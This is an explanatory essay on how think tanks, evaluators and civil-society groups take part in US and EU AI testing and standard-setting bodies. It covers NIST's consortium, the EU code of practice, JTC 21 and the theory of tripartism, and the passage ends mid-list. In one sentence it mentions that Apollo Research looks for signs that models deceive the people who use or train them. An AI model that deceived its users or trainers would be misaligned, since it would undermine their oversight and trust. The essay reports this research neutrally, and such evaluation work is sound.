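# Think tanks and independent research organisations in national AI safety consortia and AI standard setting

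## The organisations, the bodies they join and how membership works

Governments that test artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or write technical rules for them, usually bring in think tanks, non-profit testing groups and organisations that speak for consumers or civil liberties, as well as companies and universities. In the United States, the main venue is a research consortium under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. In the European Union, outside groups took part in drafting the code of practice of July 2025, a voluntary document that makers of general-purpose AI models can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Some of these groups also attend the committees that write technical standards for the Act.

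A standard is a published technical document that sets out how to make, test or manage something. Following one is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The public mostly ignores standards, but AI companies don't, because a standard for testing models can settle which dangers a developer looks for, how thoroughly it searches for them and what counts as a pass. People who study standard setting disagree about whether giving outsiders a seat on the body that writes a standard changes any of these things.

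In this dispute, an "independent organisation" is a think tank, a non-profit research or evaluation group, or a civil-society group that neither sells AI systems nor belongs to a government. The label describes only a group's formal position, so a group that fits it can still depend on AI companies for money, access to models or its staff's next jobs.

### Types of organisation

Policy institutes, which are what most people mean by think tanks, mainly produce research and advice for policymakers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), in Washington, works mainly on defence and foreign policy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, does similar work on new technologies. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at Oxford and later became a separate non-profit. RAND, which is much older and larger, grew out of a 1940s research project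 for the US Air Force and still does a great deal of contract research for the federal government.

Such institutes contribute mostly written arguments to the drafting of standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) argued that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs on institutional faith alone, without evidence that others can verify. Advocacy groups do similar work but are more open about wanting a particular result. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which describes itself as a non-profit for policy advocacy in the public interest, responded to a 2025 overhaul of the US government's AI testing centre by pressing lawmakers to give the centre enough resources and authority.

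Evaluators test AI models for dangerous or unreliable behaviour. METR, in Berkeley, is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can finish by themselves, based on how long the tasks take humans. Apollo Research, in London, looks for signs that a model deceives the people who use or train it. Evaluators need access to the models for most of their core work, unlike policy institutes.

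Rights and consumer groups speak for a particular constituency. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington non-profit, has worked on civil liberties online since the 1990s. ANEC, in Brussels, exists to represent consumers when European bodies write standards, and most of its money comes from European public institutions. Multi-stakeholder non-profits bring the interested parties together. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the best-known one, the Partnership on AI, in 2016, and its members now include universities and civil-society groups as well as companies. It counts as an independent organisation because it is a non-profit and sells no AI, though several of its founders compete to sell the systems it discusses.

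The types overlap a good deal. CSET is both a think tank and part of a university. Carnegie Mellon University hosts a centre for testing and evaluating AI that began with a $6 million award from NIST in 2024, so a university is doing an evaluator's work with government money. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for federal agencies, is even closer to the state. When MITRE announced AI centres in partnership with NIST, its president, Mark Peters, said the research would help "to ensure America's technological and marketplace dominance". This is a government's goal, and readers might reasonably ask in what sense an organisation that adopts it is independent.

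Companies do evaluation work too. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. Scale, a commercial AI company, made the benchmark and published it through a partnership with the federal testing centre, but a non-profit evaluator could have built much the same thing. Evaluators that charge for their tests are a less clear case. The definition above excludes sellers of AI systems but not sellers of testing, so a group that bills a developer for an evaluation still counts as independent, much as an accounting firm does when it audits the client that pays it.

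### The US testing centre and its three names

The federal centre that works with Scale has had three names in three years:

- **2023:** the US AI Safety Institute.
- **June 2025:** the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- **Autumn 2026:** the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre's purpose changed along with its name in 2025. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented the new centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) interpreted the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. Americans for Responsible Innovation saw the change more favourably, as a sign that the administration wanted both innovation and security.

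The centre's present list of duties supports both readings. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, it leads evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. It is also industry's main point of contact in the government, and it represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. An independent organisation that helps the centre is therefore helping a body that takes a position on how much other countries should regulate. The centre is also small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and said it had no permanent director.

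The 2026 name comes from an order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 and the White House announced the same day in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, across the executive branch. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, which probably includes spam filters. In ordinary technical use, by contrast, superintelligence means a still hypothetical intellect that outperforms the best humans in nearly every field.

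The order covers websites, reports, letters and policy documents but not statutes, and agencies apply it unevenly. Giella found a State Department page that opened with "Super Intelligence" but used "AI" four times further down. NIST quickly retitled its 2017 topic page on AI, which was called *Super intelligence* by 30 September, though the page still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its original name. Anyone searching federal documents from late 2026 needs both terms, because a federal "SI guideline" is a guideline about AI.

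NIST's consortium is a separate body from the centre. NIST created it to support the AI Safety Institute and called it the AI Safety Institute Consortium, then renamed it the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026.

### Four kinds of body

An independent organisation that wants to influence how governments test AI, or AI standards, can work through four kinds of body. These bodies differ most in who controls the final wording.

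| Body | Who convenes it | Who may join | Who decides the text | Force of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research consortium under contract (NIST consortium) | A government agency | Organisations that pass screening and sign an agreement | The agency, for anything it publishes itself | None of its own |
| Open consultation (NIST draft guidance) | A government agency | Anyone who sends a comment | The agency | Voluntary guidance |
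| Supervised drafting process (EU code of practice) | The European Commission's AI Office | Model makers, plus experts and groups that the office admits | Independent chairs write it; the Commission and member states assess it | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance |
| Formal standards committee (JTC 21 in Europe) | Private standards bodies, sometimes at a government's request | Experts from national standards bodies, plus some recognised groups | National standards bodies, by consensus and vote | Voluntary until a law or contract refers to it |

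**The consortium** resembles a joint research project. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, an organisation sends a letter of interest, which NIST screens, and then signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA). This contract also restricts what members may say in public about the consortium. Foreign organisations may apply, but individuals may not. Each member must name in its contract every person who will take part, even informally. Members must also contribute expertise, products, data or models. A company can offer any of these, whereas a think tank will usually have only expertise. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)* page records more than 600 letters of interest in the first round, from November 2023 to January 2024.

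Members work in task groups, and NIST planned six for the relaunch in August 2026. One will identify and rank the gaps and open questions in the science of AI evaluation, and another will restart earlier work on chemical and biological security. A third will work with IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, on making language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis. Some civil-liberties groups that join will be uncomfortable with that project, even if they don't work on it.

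The task group most relevant to standards is the one that writes "zero drafts". A zero draft is a preliminary text of a standard, as complete as its writers can make it, which companies and standards bodies then turn into a final version through a private-sector process. NIST is developing one on how to test whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use. Consortium members can thus shape a standard at its earliest and most open stage. But an organisation that belongs to the task group and not to the later committee has no say in how the text changes after the handover.

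Some organisations deal with the testing centre directly. CAISI's remit includes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and NIST has announced a CRADA between the centre and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for studying data and models without exposing them. Consortium members sign the same legal type of contract, but OpenMined's creates a two-party relationship with the centre rather than membership in a group of hundreds.

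**An open consultation** asks much less of participants. The agency publishes a draft, sets a deadline and reads the comments it receives. Commenters need no screening and sign no contract, so they remain free to criticise the draft in public. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March on a draft about testing language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened another round on 24 November, with a deadline of 22 February 2027. ("Uplift" is the extra ability an AI system gives its user, for example someone trying to make a weapon.)

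The weakness of public consultations is that organisations see a draft only after the agency has chosen its questions. Some experts can also give their views earlier than others. When NIST (2026) released a draft on attacks against AI systems on 9 November, it said the text drew on conversations with experts in the field, which took place before the public comment period began.

**A supervised drafting process** falls between a consultation and a committee. The EU code of practice is the main example. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may invite model makers to help draw up such a code, and civil-society groups, academics and other experts may support the work. Independent chairs wrote successive drafts and took comments on each, so participants could see whether the text changed after they objected, but they had no vote on it. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that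 signs and follows it has a recognised way to show regulators that it meets its duties under the Act.

**Formal standards committees** have the most elaborate and longest-established procedures. The standards for the AI Act come from JTC 21, a joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Both are private non-profits, not EU bodies, with members in 34 countries, and companies make up most of the membership of the national bodies beneath them, according to CEPS's *With the AI Act, we need to mind the standards gap* (2023). CEPS, itself a Brussels think tank, concluded that companies have more decision-making power than civil society by design, and more money to spend on taking part. It also complained that JTC 21 did not publish the names of its members and experts. The article dates from April 2023, before the Act became law, so it is a better guide to the committee's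 structure than to its current practices. By then the Commission had drafted a request that CEN and CENELEC include civil society and human rights expertise. Taking part does not give an organisation a vote, because the national bodies hold the votes.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

None of the four bodies can pass a law. Their texts become binding when somebody with power over a company, such as a legislature, a customer or a court, decides to rely on them.

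*Law* is the most direct route, and the EU has a formal system for it. The Act sets general requirements, for example that a high-risk AI system must be accurate and robust, but does not specify how accurate or by what test. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard that fills in the detail. If it accepts the result, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and the document becomes a harmonised standard. Regulators must then presume that a system which follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. A company may choose another method, but it then has to prove that the method is good enough, and few companies will want to do that when a ready-made standard exists. Most of the market therefore follows the standard, although it is formally voluntary. CEPS noted that these standards would help to define when an AI system respects fundamental rights,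 which most people would call a political question.

American practice is looser. In a 2026 report on how to judge AI standards, NIST describes a "private sector-led approach" in which standards should promote innovation, competition and public trust while minimising harm. Legislators can still write voluntary guidance into law. Under Texas's 2025 AI act, substantial compliance with a NIST risk-management profile, which was written as advice, can form part of a defence.

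*Procurement* lets a government require a test or a standard through its contracts, without a new law. Because the government is a very large customer, suppliers that want the sale must comply, and they will often apply the same practice to all their customers because running two versions costs more. The United States already has a channel for this. NIST reports an agreement between its testing centre and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation when agencies buy through USAi, a federal platform for AI tools. If a method from a NIST draft ends up in those evaluations, it will matter to any company that sells to the government, even if the draft is labelled voluntary.

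*Liability* applies after something has gone wrong. A person harmed by a product may sue its maker for negligence, and the court must then decide what a reasonably careful company would have done. A published standard is useful evidence of this. Ignoring it makes a company's conduct harder to defend, while following it helps but is rarely a complete defence. Insurers can apply the same pressure earlier by asking about standards before they set a premium. It is hard to tell how far this has happened for AI. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), which a little-known group sent to the consultation on language-model testing, states that evaluation results increasingly inform insurance underwriting, regulatory compliance and third-party certification. This is one commenter's account, not evidence from insurers or courts. If it is right, some people who rely on these results will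 be underwriters and compliance officers with no technical training, and the group asked NIST to write with them in mind.

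## The case for giving independent organisations a seat

Once buyers, insurers and courts rely on a standard, a mistake in it can do a lot of damage. Some people who want independent organisations involved when governments write standards stress expertise, arguing that outsiders know things officials don't and have less reason than companies to keep quiet about them. Others stress accountability, arguing that officials who deal with the same few companies for years may become lenient with them, and that an outsider with some power can make that harder.

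### Knowledge that governments lack

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argued that governments ideally serve the public but have less money than the private sector and are often short of expertise, while companies move faster but don't necessarily have the public interest at heart.

NIST more or less conceded that governments need outside expertise when it invited organisations to join its consortium. President Biden had just ordered the agency to write guidance on generative AI, develop benchmarks for auditing what AI systems can do, and set up environments for testing them. NIST (2023) said it would "rely heavily" on industry and other interested parties for this work, and asked for skills ranging from AI metrology, the science of measuring such systems, to economic analysis.

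Companies could supply most of that, but a developer who helps to design a test usually has a product that must pass it. The test can end up favouring that product even without bad faith, since engineers naturally think first of the failures they already know how to fix. A survey of the field, *AI Alignment* (2023), therefore gave universities and non-profits the jobs of advising governments and counterbalancing corporate interests where companies hold most of the information.

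When the consortium launched in February 2024, NIST collected many members' reasons for joining in *AISIC Member Perspectives*. The evaluators mostly wrote about measurement. Elizabeth Barnes of METR welcomed an effort that took the difficulty of measuring AI seriously, and wanted to help turn evaluation into a field of science and practice. Adam Gleave of FAR AI, a non-profit research group, pointed out that most engineers have technical standards for testing whether a system is safe, while AI developers have little such guidance. Gleave offered experience in attacking models to find their weaknesses. Siméon Campos of SaferAI considered the most important question in AI governance to be whether a given frontier system is "safe enough", which nobody can answer without an agreed way to measure safety.

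The think tanks were vaguer about what they would contribute. Paul Scharre of CNAS (2024) agreed that the science of measuring AI safety had to advance, but the announcement named no particular skill that CNAS would bring. In *FAS joins US AI Safety Institute Research Consortium* (2024), Dan Correa, chief executive of the Federation of American Scientists, called rigorous analysis of AI's effects essential to public trust. The federation offered its knowledge of science and technology policy, which is useful to an agency writing guidance but not to anyone running tests.

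Rights groups offered knowledge of the people AI systems affect. UnidosUS, a Latino civil-rights organisation, wanted affected communities to have "a powerful seat at the table". Taraaz, a small human-rights group, offered to evaluate models in several languages. A model that passes every test in English can still give dangerous answers in Spanish, which a committee of English-speaking engineers might never check. Data & Society, a research institute, wanted social effects considered from the earliest stages of the work, before anyone had decided what to measure.

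These launch-day statements read like press releases, and Meta, Google and Palantir wrote in much the same terms. Very few members mentioned independence (UL Research Institutes, part of an old product-testing organisation, was an exception), and none said that companies had a conflict of interest. The statements are good evidence of what the groups hoped to offer, but not of whether they delivered it.

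Expertise is also a weaker argument for a seat than advocates sometimes suppose. A government that lacks knowledge can hire people, commission a study or ask for written comments without giving an outsider a permanent place, let alone any power over the result. To justify either, advocates need a reason to distrust the officials as well as the companies.

### The regulator's dilemma

The usual reason for giving independent organisations a seat is the risk of capture, in which a body that should serve the public comes to serve a narrower interest, with or without bribery. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the standard explanation, which is that an industry has more money than the general public and cares more about each rule, so regulation gradually shifts towards what the industry wants. It cites work by Thomas Metcalf arguing that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology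 changes quickly and a few companies hold most of the information and resources.

Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, proposed a remedy in *Tripartism* (1991) and developed it more fully in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The remedy, tripartism, is to make a public-interest group a full third party alongside the regulator and the firm.

They started from a study of 96 Australian regulators, in which Braithwaite and a colleague, Peter Grabosky, found that some were much more cooperative with business than others. The cooperative ones tended to oversee few companies in a single industry, send the same inspectors back repeatedly, and recruit inspectors from that industry. These conditions favour capture as much as they favour trust. The traditional remedies, such as rotating staff and limiting their discretion, reduce capture but also make cooperation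 harder.

Ayres and Braithwaite extended a game that the political scientist John Scholz had built around pollution control. The firm can comply in good faith or evade the rules, and the agency can be flexible or enforce every rule to the letter. In Scholz's illustration, if both cooperate, the firm spends $2 million and removes 100 tons of sulphur. If the firm evades a flexible agency, it spends $1 million and removes 50 tons. If the firm invests in a clever new method and the agency still insists on the official equipment, the firm spends $4 million and removes 125 tons. If the firm evades and the agency enforces every rule, the firm spends $3 million and removes 75 tons, which is worse for both than cooperation.

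This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by turning on the other, whatever the other does, yet both lose if both do it. Players who meet repeatedly can escape by playing tit for tat, which means cooperating until the other side cheats and then punishing it until it stops. The firm behaves because it expects punishment. A captured agency has come to care about the firm's profits and lets the cheating go, so the firm no longer expects to be punished.

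### What a third player changes

Suppose an AI developer deals with a testing agency year after year. The developer can search hard for dangerous behaviour and report what it finds, or it can do the minimum and hide the rest. All the numbers in this table are invented, including the 0.6 points a year that the developer loses for each body it wins over.

| Situation (invented points per year) | Developer | Public |
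|---|---|---|
| Developer is honest, agency is flexible | 3 | 3 |
| Developer cheats, agency punishes it | 2 | 2 |
| Developer cheats and has won over the agency; there is no outside group | 4 − 0.6 = 3.4 | 0 |
| Developer cheats and has won over the agency, but an outside group enforces the rules | 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 | 2 |
| Developer cheats and has won over both the agency and the group | 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 | 0 |
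| Developer is honest, but an over-zealous group enforces every rule anyway | 0 | 4 |

Without an outside group, the developer earns more from capture (3.4 points) than from honesty (3 points). With one group watching, capture earns the developer 1.4 points if it leaves the group alone and 2.8 if it wins the group over as well, so it stays honest. This result depends on how many points the developer loses by winning over each body. If it lost only 0.3 points per body, capture would still earn more than honesty with one group watching, and it would take three groups to make honesty the better choice.

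The last row shows how an over-zealous group can leave the public worse off. The public gets 4 points for a year, but the developer learns that it gets nothing for being honest and 2 points for cheating and taking the punishment. It therefore switches to cheating, and the public ends up with 2 points instead of the 3 it had before the group arrived.

The group can take the developer to court itself or act against the officials who should have done so. Ayres and Braithwaite took the second idea from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who used the term "metanorm" for a norm of punishing people who fail to punish violations. In Axelrod's simulations, adding a metanorm made stable compliance much more likely.

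A little capture can be useful. An agency that gives no weight to the developer's interests prefers to be strict even with an honest developer, because the public then scores 4 instead of 3. With the numbers above, and ignoring lobbying costs, an agency that gives the developer's points between a quarter and a half of the weight in its decisions is reasonable with honest developers and tough on dishonest ones. Above a half, it starts letting cheats go. Ayres and Braithwaite call the helpful kind "efficient capture", and they want the outside group to have some sympathy for the developer too.

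### Three powers

These results depend on more than a seat. Besides a seat at the table when the firm and the agency negotiate, Ayres and Braithwaite require two other powers. The group and all its members must have "access to all the information that is available to the regulator", and the group must have "the same standing to sue or prosecute" under the relevant law as the regulator.

Each power supports the others. A group that can't see the evidence can't tell an honest firm from a cheat. If it has no place in the negotiation, it may learn of the deal only after the firm has spent money on it, and then campaign to undo it. Under the proposal, groups would go to court only as a last resort, but they would need that option to be taken seriously in negotiations. Private enforcement may also help a regulator that is short of staff. In *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, Braithwaite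 (2005) suggested that non-governmental groups could make up for weak state capacity in developing countries, perhaps by collecting fees for successful private prosecutions. The small American testing centre arguably lacks capacity too.

No arrangement in AI standard setting described so far gives an outside group all three powers. A member of NIST's consortium gets a place in a research group, but membership doesn't entitle it to see what developers show the testing centre. It also has nobody to sue, because NIST isn't a regulator and its guidance is voluntary. People who cite tripartism in support of a consortium seat are therefore relying on an argument that depends on powers the seat mostly doesn't provide.

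Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme is also an imperfect match for standard setting because they designed it for enforcing rules that a legislature had already settled. They thought it might be worth extending to writing rules, but said that a single public-interest group would then be too narrow a basis. On committees that write product standards, they saw little prospect of consumer representatives matching the influence of industry's technical experts. They hoped only that a technically literate outsider might make the drafters more mindful of consumers and, if that failed, raise the alarm outside the committee. Their theory probably gives no grounds for expecting more from an AI think tank on a standards committee, and even this depends on the think tank being free to speak.

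### Zealots and weaklings

Companies have an obvious reason to fear the kind of group in the last row of the table. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that activists may enjoy a fight more than a settlement, and that a group that lives on donations may lose them if it becomes conciliatory. But they argued that exclusion causes much of this zeal. A group that can't tell whether a developer is honest does best to demand strict enforcement every time, because strict enforcement gives the public a score of 4 rather than 3 if the developer is honest and 2 rather than 0 if it isn't. A group with better information can reserve that demand for dishonest developers.

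Ayres and Braithwaite had mixed evidence. Scholz found that workplace-safety enforcement in 34 American states was less effective where labour was more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite objected that Scholz had measured involvement by counting complaints, which are a weak form of participation, and that poor enforcement might have caused the complaints. Joseph Rees studied joint safety committees of workers and managers and found that they agreed on practical fixes most of the time. When they disagreed, managers sometimes announced the answer and the workers gave way. From this and similar research, Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that weakness and apathy were bigger problems than zeal.

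They also defined the role broadly. Trade unions qualified, and an association of car-rental firms might too, if it was best placed to contest the quality of cars. This definition may be too broad for AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator would attract interest groups seeking rules that slow the technology down, such as requiring a licensed professional to review any AI output in their field. A professional association could easily present such a rule as consumer protection, and might sincerely believe that it was.

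### Who guards the guardian?

A company can win over a watchdog as well as a regulator, and it could also win over anyone appointed to oversee the watchdog. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed keeping the watchdog's position open to rivals. They borrowed the idea from economics, where a lone seller may keep its prices down if a newcomer could easily enter the market and undercut it. Similarly, a group that becomes too lenient should have to worry that another group will take its seat, or that its own members will vote out its leaders. If a company wins over every existing group, somebody has a reason to found a new one.

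They had a working example from standard setting. In the early 1980s one of the authors ran the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, which had the resources to sit on only about fifty standards committees at a time. It turned down many other invitations "for the time being" but asked for the drafts and minutes, and the drafters on those committees knew that it could still turn up.

The answer has limits. Few real markets work like the one in the theory, and the political scientist Ross Cheit argued that it matters who actually takes part, not who could. Rivals also need to know what the current group has agreed to. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that their scheme could fail where secrecy is unavoidable, and gave chemical weapons as the example. Tests of whether an AI model can help someone make such a weapon raise the same difficulty.

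Competition among evaluators is also weak because few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and those that can often need the developer's permission to do it properly. This gives developers some say over who can compete to evaluate their models.

The paper also argues that governments should refuse these powers to groups that aren't democratically run. A trade union or a consumer federation could meet that condition. Most think tanks and evaluators answer to a board and to funders, and have no voting members who could remove leaders who became too friendly with industry. On a strict reading, METR and CNAS wouldn't qualify.

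Somebody must also choose among the rival groups, and if the agency does, it can pick ones it finds agreeable. *Tripartism* mentions two ways to avoid this, both proposed by other scholars. Political parties could put their choice of groups to voters at elections, or every citizen could receive a voucher to direct public money to a group. Neither is likely to decide who sits on an AI committee soon. A later critique, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the subtler ways interest groups exert influence, and doubts that their reforms would make regulation serve the general welfare any better.

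Ayres and Braithwaite called their case "purely theoretical" and asked others to find out where it holds. In AI, open rivalry between watchdogs is most plausible in public consultations, where anyone can read the draft and raise an objection that another group has dropped. It is least plausible in confidential testing of the most dangerous models, where a captured watchdog would do the most harm.

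## Two rival cases: leave standards to companies, or return them to public authority

Supporters of including independent organisations in standard setting assume that companies, officials and outsiders can usefully write standards together. Two groups of critics doubt this. Some think that the companies that build and use a technology should lead, and that outsiders mostly get in their way. Others think that a public authority should decide questions about people's rights, rather than a committee, however many charities sit on it.

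### The American tradition

People who favour company leadership argue that because most standards are voluntary, a standard needs the support of the companies that will use it. Their engineers build and run the systems and know which tests find real faults, and the companies pay for whatever a standard requires. If outsiders write a test that takes a developer six weeks and finds nothing, developers will ignore it and nobody will be safer. On this view, the easiest way to win companies' support is to let them lead the writing.

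Congress put a version of this idea into law in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995. A federal agency that needs a standard for a regulation or a purchase must normally use a "voluntary consensus standard", which private organisations write under fair procedures, rather than write its own. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to do this in Circular A-119. In the current version, OMB (2016) called reliance on private-sector leadership the government's primary strategy for standards. An agency that uses its own standard instead must send OMB a written explanation through NIST.

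This duty has broad exceptions. Agencies may depart from a private standard when using it would be unlawful or "impractical", and OMB's definition of impractical covers a standard that is merely less useful than another. If no suitable private standard exists, as in much of AI testing, an agency may write its own.

Company leadership has never officially meant that companies set standards alone, either. Under the OMB circular, a standards body must be open to interested parties and balanced, with "no single interest dominating the decision-making". It must give people time to study drafts and object to them, hear appeals about procedure, and seek consensus, which OMB defines as general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the private non-profit that accredits American standards developers, has similar requirements. Its traditional test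 of balance for a safety standard is that no single interest, such as manufacturers, makes up more than a third of the voting group. For other standards, no interest should have a majority.

An independent organisation gets fewer guarantees from NIST's consortium. OMB's conditions apply to private standards bodies, so they would protect a dissenting think tank only after NIST had passed a zero draft to one of them.

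OMB also advises agencies that a standard that sets terms or measurement methods, and is mainly empirical, ordinarily needs less scrutiny than one that involves "less objective" factors. In AI, a method for counting how often a model gives usable instructions for making a toxin would need less scrutiny than a limit on how many such answers society should tolerate. Engineers have a strong claim to lead on the method but a much weaker claim to set the limit, because other people will suffer if they set it badly.

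### The Action Plan and the complaint about crowds

The Trump administration restated the case for company leadership in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan's introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprinted with comments from CNAS researchers, states, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". This goes further than the 1995 law, which relies on companies for their practical knowledge. The administration assumed that the size of a country's industry decides whose standards prevail, and it wanted those standards to be American.

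They still gave the government many tasks. They blamed slow adoption of AI in many sectors partly on a lack of clear risk-management standards, as ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025) reported, and proposed that NIST bring together public, private and academic participants in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture. According to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, they also wanted NIST to convene its consortium to work on the science of measuring AI systems. The testing centre's agreements with developers remained voluntary, according to a House Science Committee hearing briefing (2026). Under this approach, a federal agency chooses many of the topics and hosts the meetings, while companies decide how much to cooperate. Independent organisations may take part, but the argument about industrial dominance does not require their involvement.

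In Europe, companies have complained that too many outsiders took part. After the first draft of the EU code of practice appeared in late 2024, the CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, published a critique on its blog, the Disruptive Competition Project. *AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* put the number of participants at around 1,000 and said that developers of general-purpose models made up only 4% of them. The association considered the process unbalanced because these developers knew the technology best and would have to apply the code. It also complained that participants had only 10 days to comment on the draft, and that the drafters had about two weeks to deal with hundreds of responses.

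The 4% figure is weaker evidence than the association suggested. It still amounts to about 40 participants, from an industry with only a handful of leading developers, and participants had no vote, so nobody could be outvoted. The complaint about time is more convincing. A drafter with two weeks to read hundreds of responses could easily miss the one from an engineer who knows why a proposed test won't work. But short deadlines also hurt small non-profits, probably more than they hurt a company that can assign a team of lawyers.

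The association also objected to the draft's proposal for compulsory outside assessments. It argued that few third parties could do the work in time, which was a reasonable worry, and that developers should decide whether and when to involve outsiders. Under that arrangement, evaluators would get work only from developers who invited them.

### Balance on paper

Critics can accept the companies' claims about expertise and still doubt that American-style procedures produce balanced standards. Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021) found in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* that most standards organisations have rules on openness, balance, consensus and appeals. But balance has no generally accepted definition, and organisations apply it in very different ways. In Europe, the Commission and its critics disagree about whether company representatives make up a majority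 of JTC 21's experts.

Suppose a committee has 30 voting members: ten from AI developers, ten from companies that buy AI systems, and ten from universities, consultancies and charities. This satisfies ANSI's one-third test. Now suppose each developer pays its representative to spend two days a week on the standard, while the charities and universities can spare two days a month. The developers will do more than four times as much work as the third group. They will write most of the first drafts and most of the replies to objections, and the third group will spend its time reading them. Some of the consultants may also have developers as clients. None of this breaks a rule, so an appeal about procedure would fail.

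OMB recognises part of this problem and asks agencies to consider, among many other factors, whether fees and other barriers keep small companies and public-interest groups out of a standards body. Defenders of company leadership can give the fair but partial answer that people who do the work deserve more say, and that governments could pay for charities to do more of it.

A standard must suit its users to succeed, but that isn't enough to justify leaving standards to companies. Companies may adopt a standard widely because it requires little of them. People rejected for a job or a loan by an AI system don't choose the standard, so its popularity among companies is almost no evidence that it protects them.

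### Rights in private committees

Some critics conclude that more seats for outsiders would make matters worse, because a seat without power makes other people's decisions look more legitimate. Patricia Shaw, a consultant on AI ethics, saw the problem from inside JTC 21 while working for Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, whose liaison status let it take part but not vote. *Now that the AI Act has been politically agreed, what's next?* (Shaw, 2024) describes a process that is opaque to outsiders and difficult even for participants, because information is missing and there are too many documents.

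An official can then cite the outsiders' presence whether or not anyone took their advice. In September 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into how the European Commission ensures that AI standard setting is transparent and inclusive. In its reply, the Commission named consumer, trade-union, environmental and small-business organisations that follow JTC 21's work, and pointed out that some lead groups within it. Leading a group probably brings influence, but it doesn't give an organisation a vote on the finished standard. Shaw urged civil-society groups to learn the rules, prepare as strategically as the companies do and look for consensus with them, and did not recommend a boycott, which would leave the text to companies and national bodies.

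The other objection is that a laboratory can test whether a kettle overheats but can't settle what counts as fair hiring. The EU's system of harmonised standards grew out of product safety, and the AI Act extends it to fundamental rights, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. An AI system that makes no mistakes will accept 50 men and 30 women. To accept 40 of each, the employer must turn away ten qualified men and take ten unqualified women. Engineers can build either system and measure it accurately, but the choice of which one the law should require depends on what people think fairness is and on why fewer of the women were qualified.

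According to *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), standards bodies lack both the authority and the knowledge to make rules about fundamental rights. The paper notes the irony that private organisations are the first to point this out, probably because they would rather avoid the subject. There may also be a legal problem, because in two 1958 judgments, both called *Meroni*, the EU's top court limited European institutions' power to delegate wide discretion to other bodies. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) predicted that the AI Act might draw more attention to this constitutional problem.

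The same court ruled in *James Elliott Construction* in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The Commission told the Ombudsman that a standard gains this status only after the Commission has published a reference to it in the Official Journal. Until then, it argued, the public has no overriding right to see working drafts or minutes. People outside the committee can comment on a draft during a public enquiry, but they can't follow the arguments that produced it.

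Political scientists make a broader complaint about a democratic deficit. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, a conference paper, accepts that legislatures may hand decisions to experts, as many do with central banks, but only on three conditions. The experts must be free from undue influence by vested interests ("epistemic independence"). They must reason soundly and draw on a wide range of expertise ("epistemic integrity"). They must also keep to a legitimate role, in which technical authority doesn't crowd out democratic accountability. The paper finds serious failings in how the EU sets AI standards, partly because, by its count, corporate members hold a majority on the joint committee.

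The condition about the experts' role is the hardest for a committee to meet. Replacing half the company engineers on JTC 21 with staff from charities and think tanks would probably make the committee more independent of industry. But the new members would still be deciding what fairness means, and voters wouldn't have chosen them either. On this view, giving independent organisations real power over such questions would also be a mistake.

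### Common specifications

The usual public alternative is a set of "common specifications", technical requirements that the Commission adopts itself. The European Commission's *Article 41* page sets out when the AI Act allows them. The Commission must first have asked the European standards bodies for a harmonised standard, and at least one of these things must have gone wrong:

- none of the bodies accepted the request;
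- they missed the deadline;
- the standard they wrote does too little about fundamental rights;
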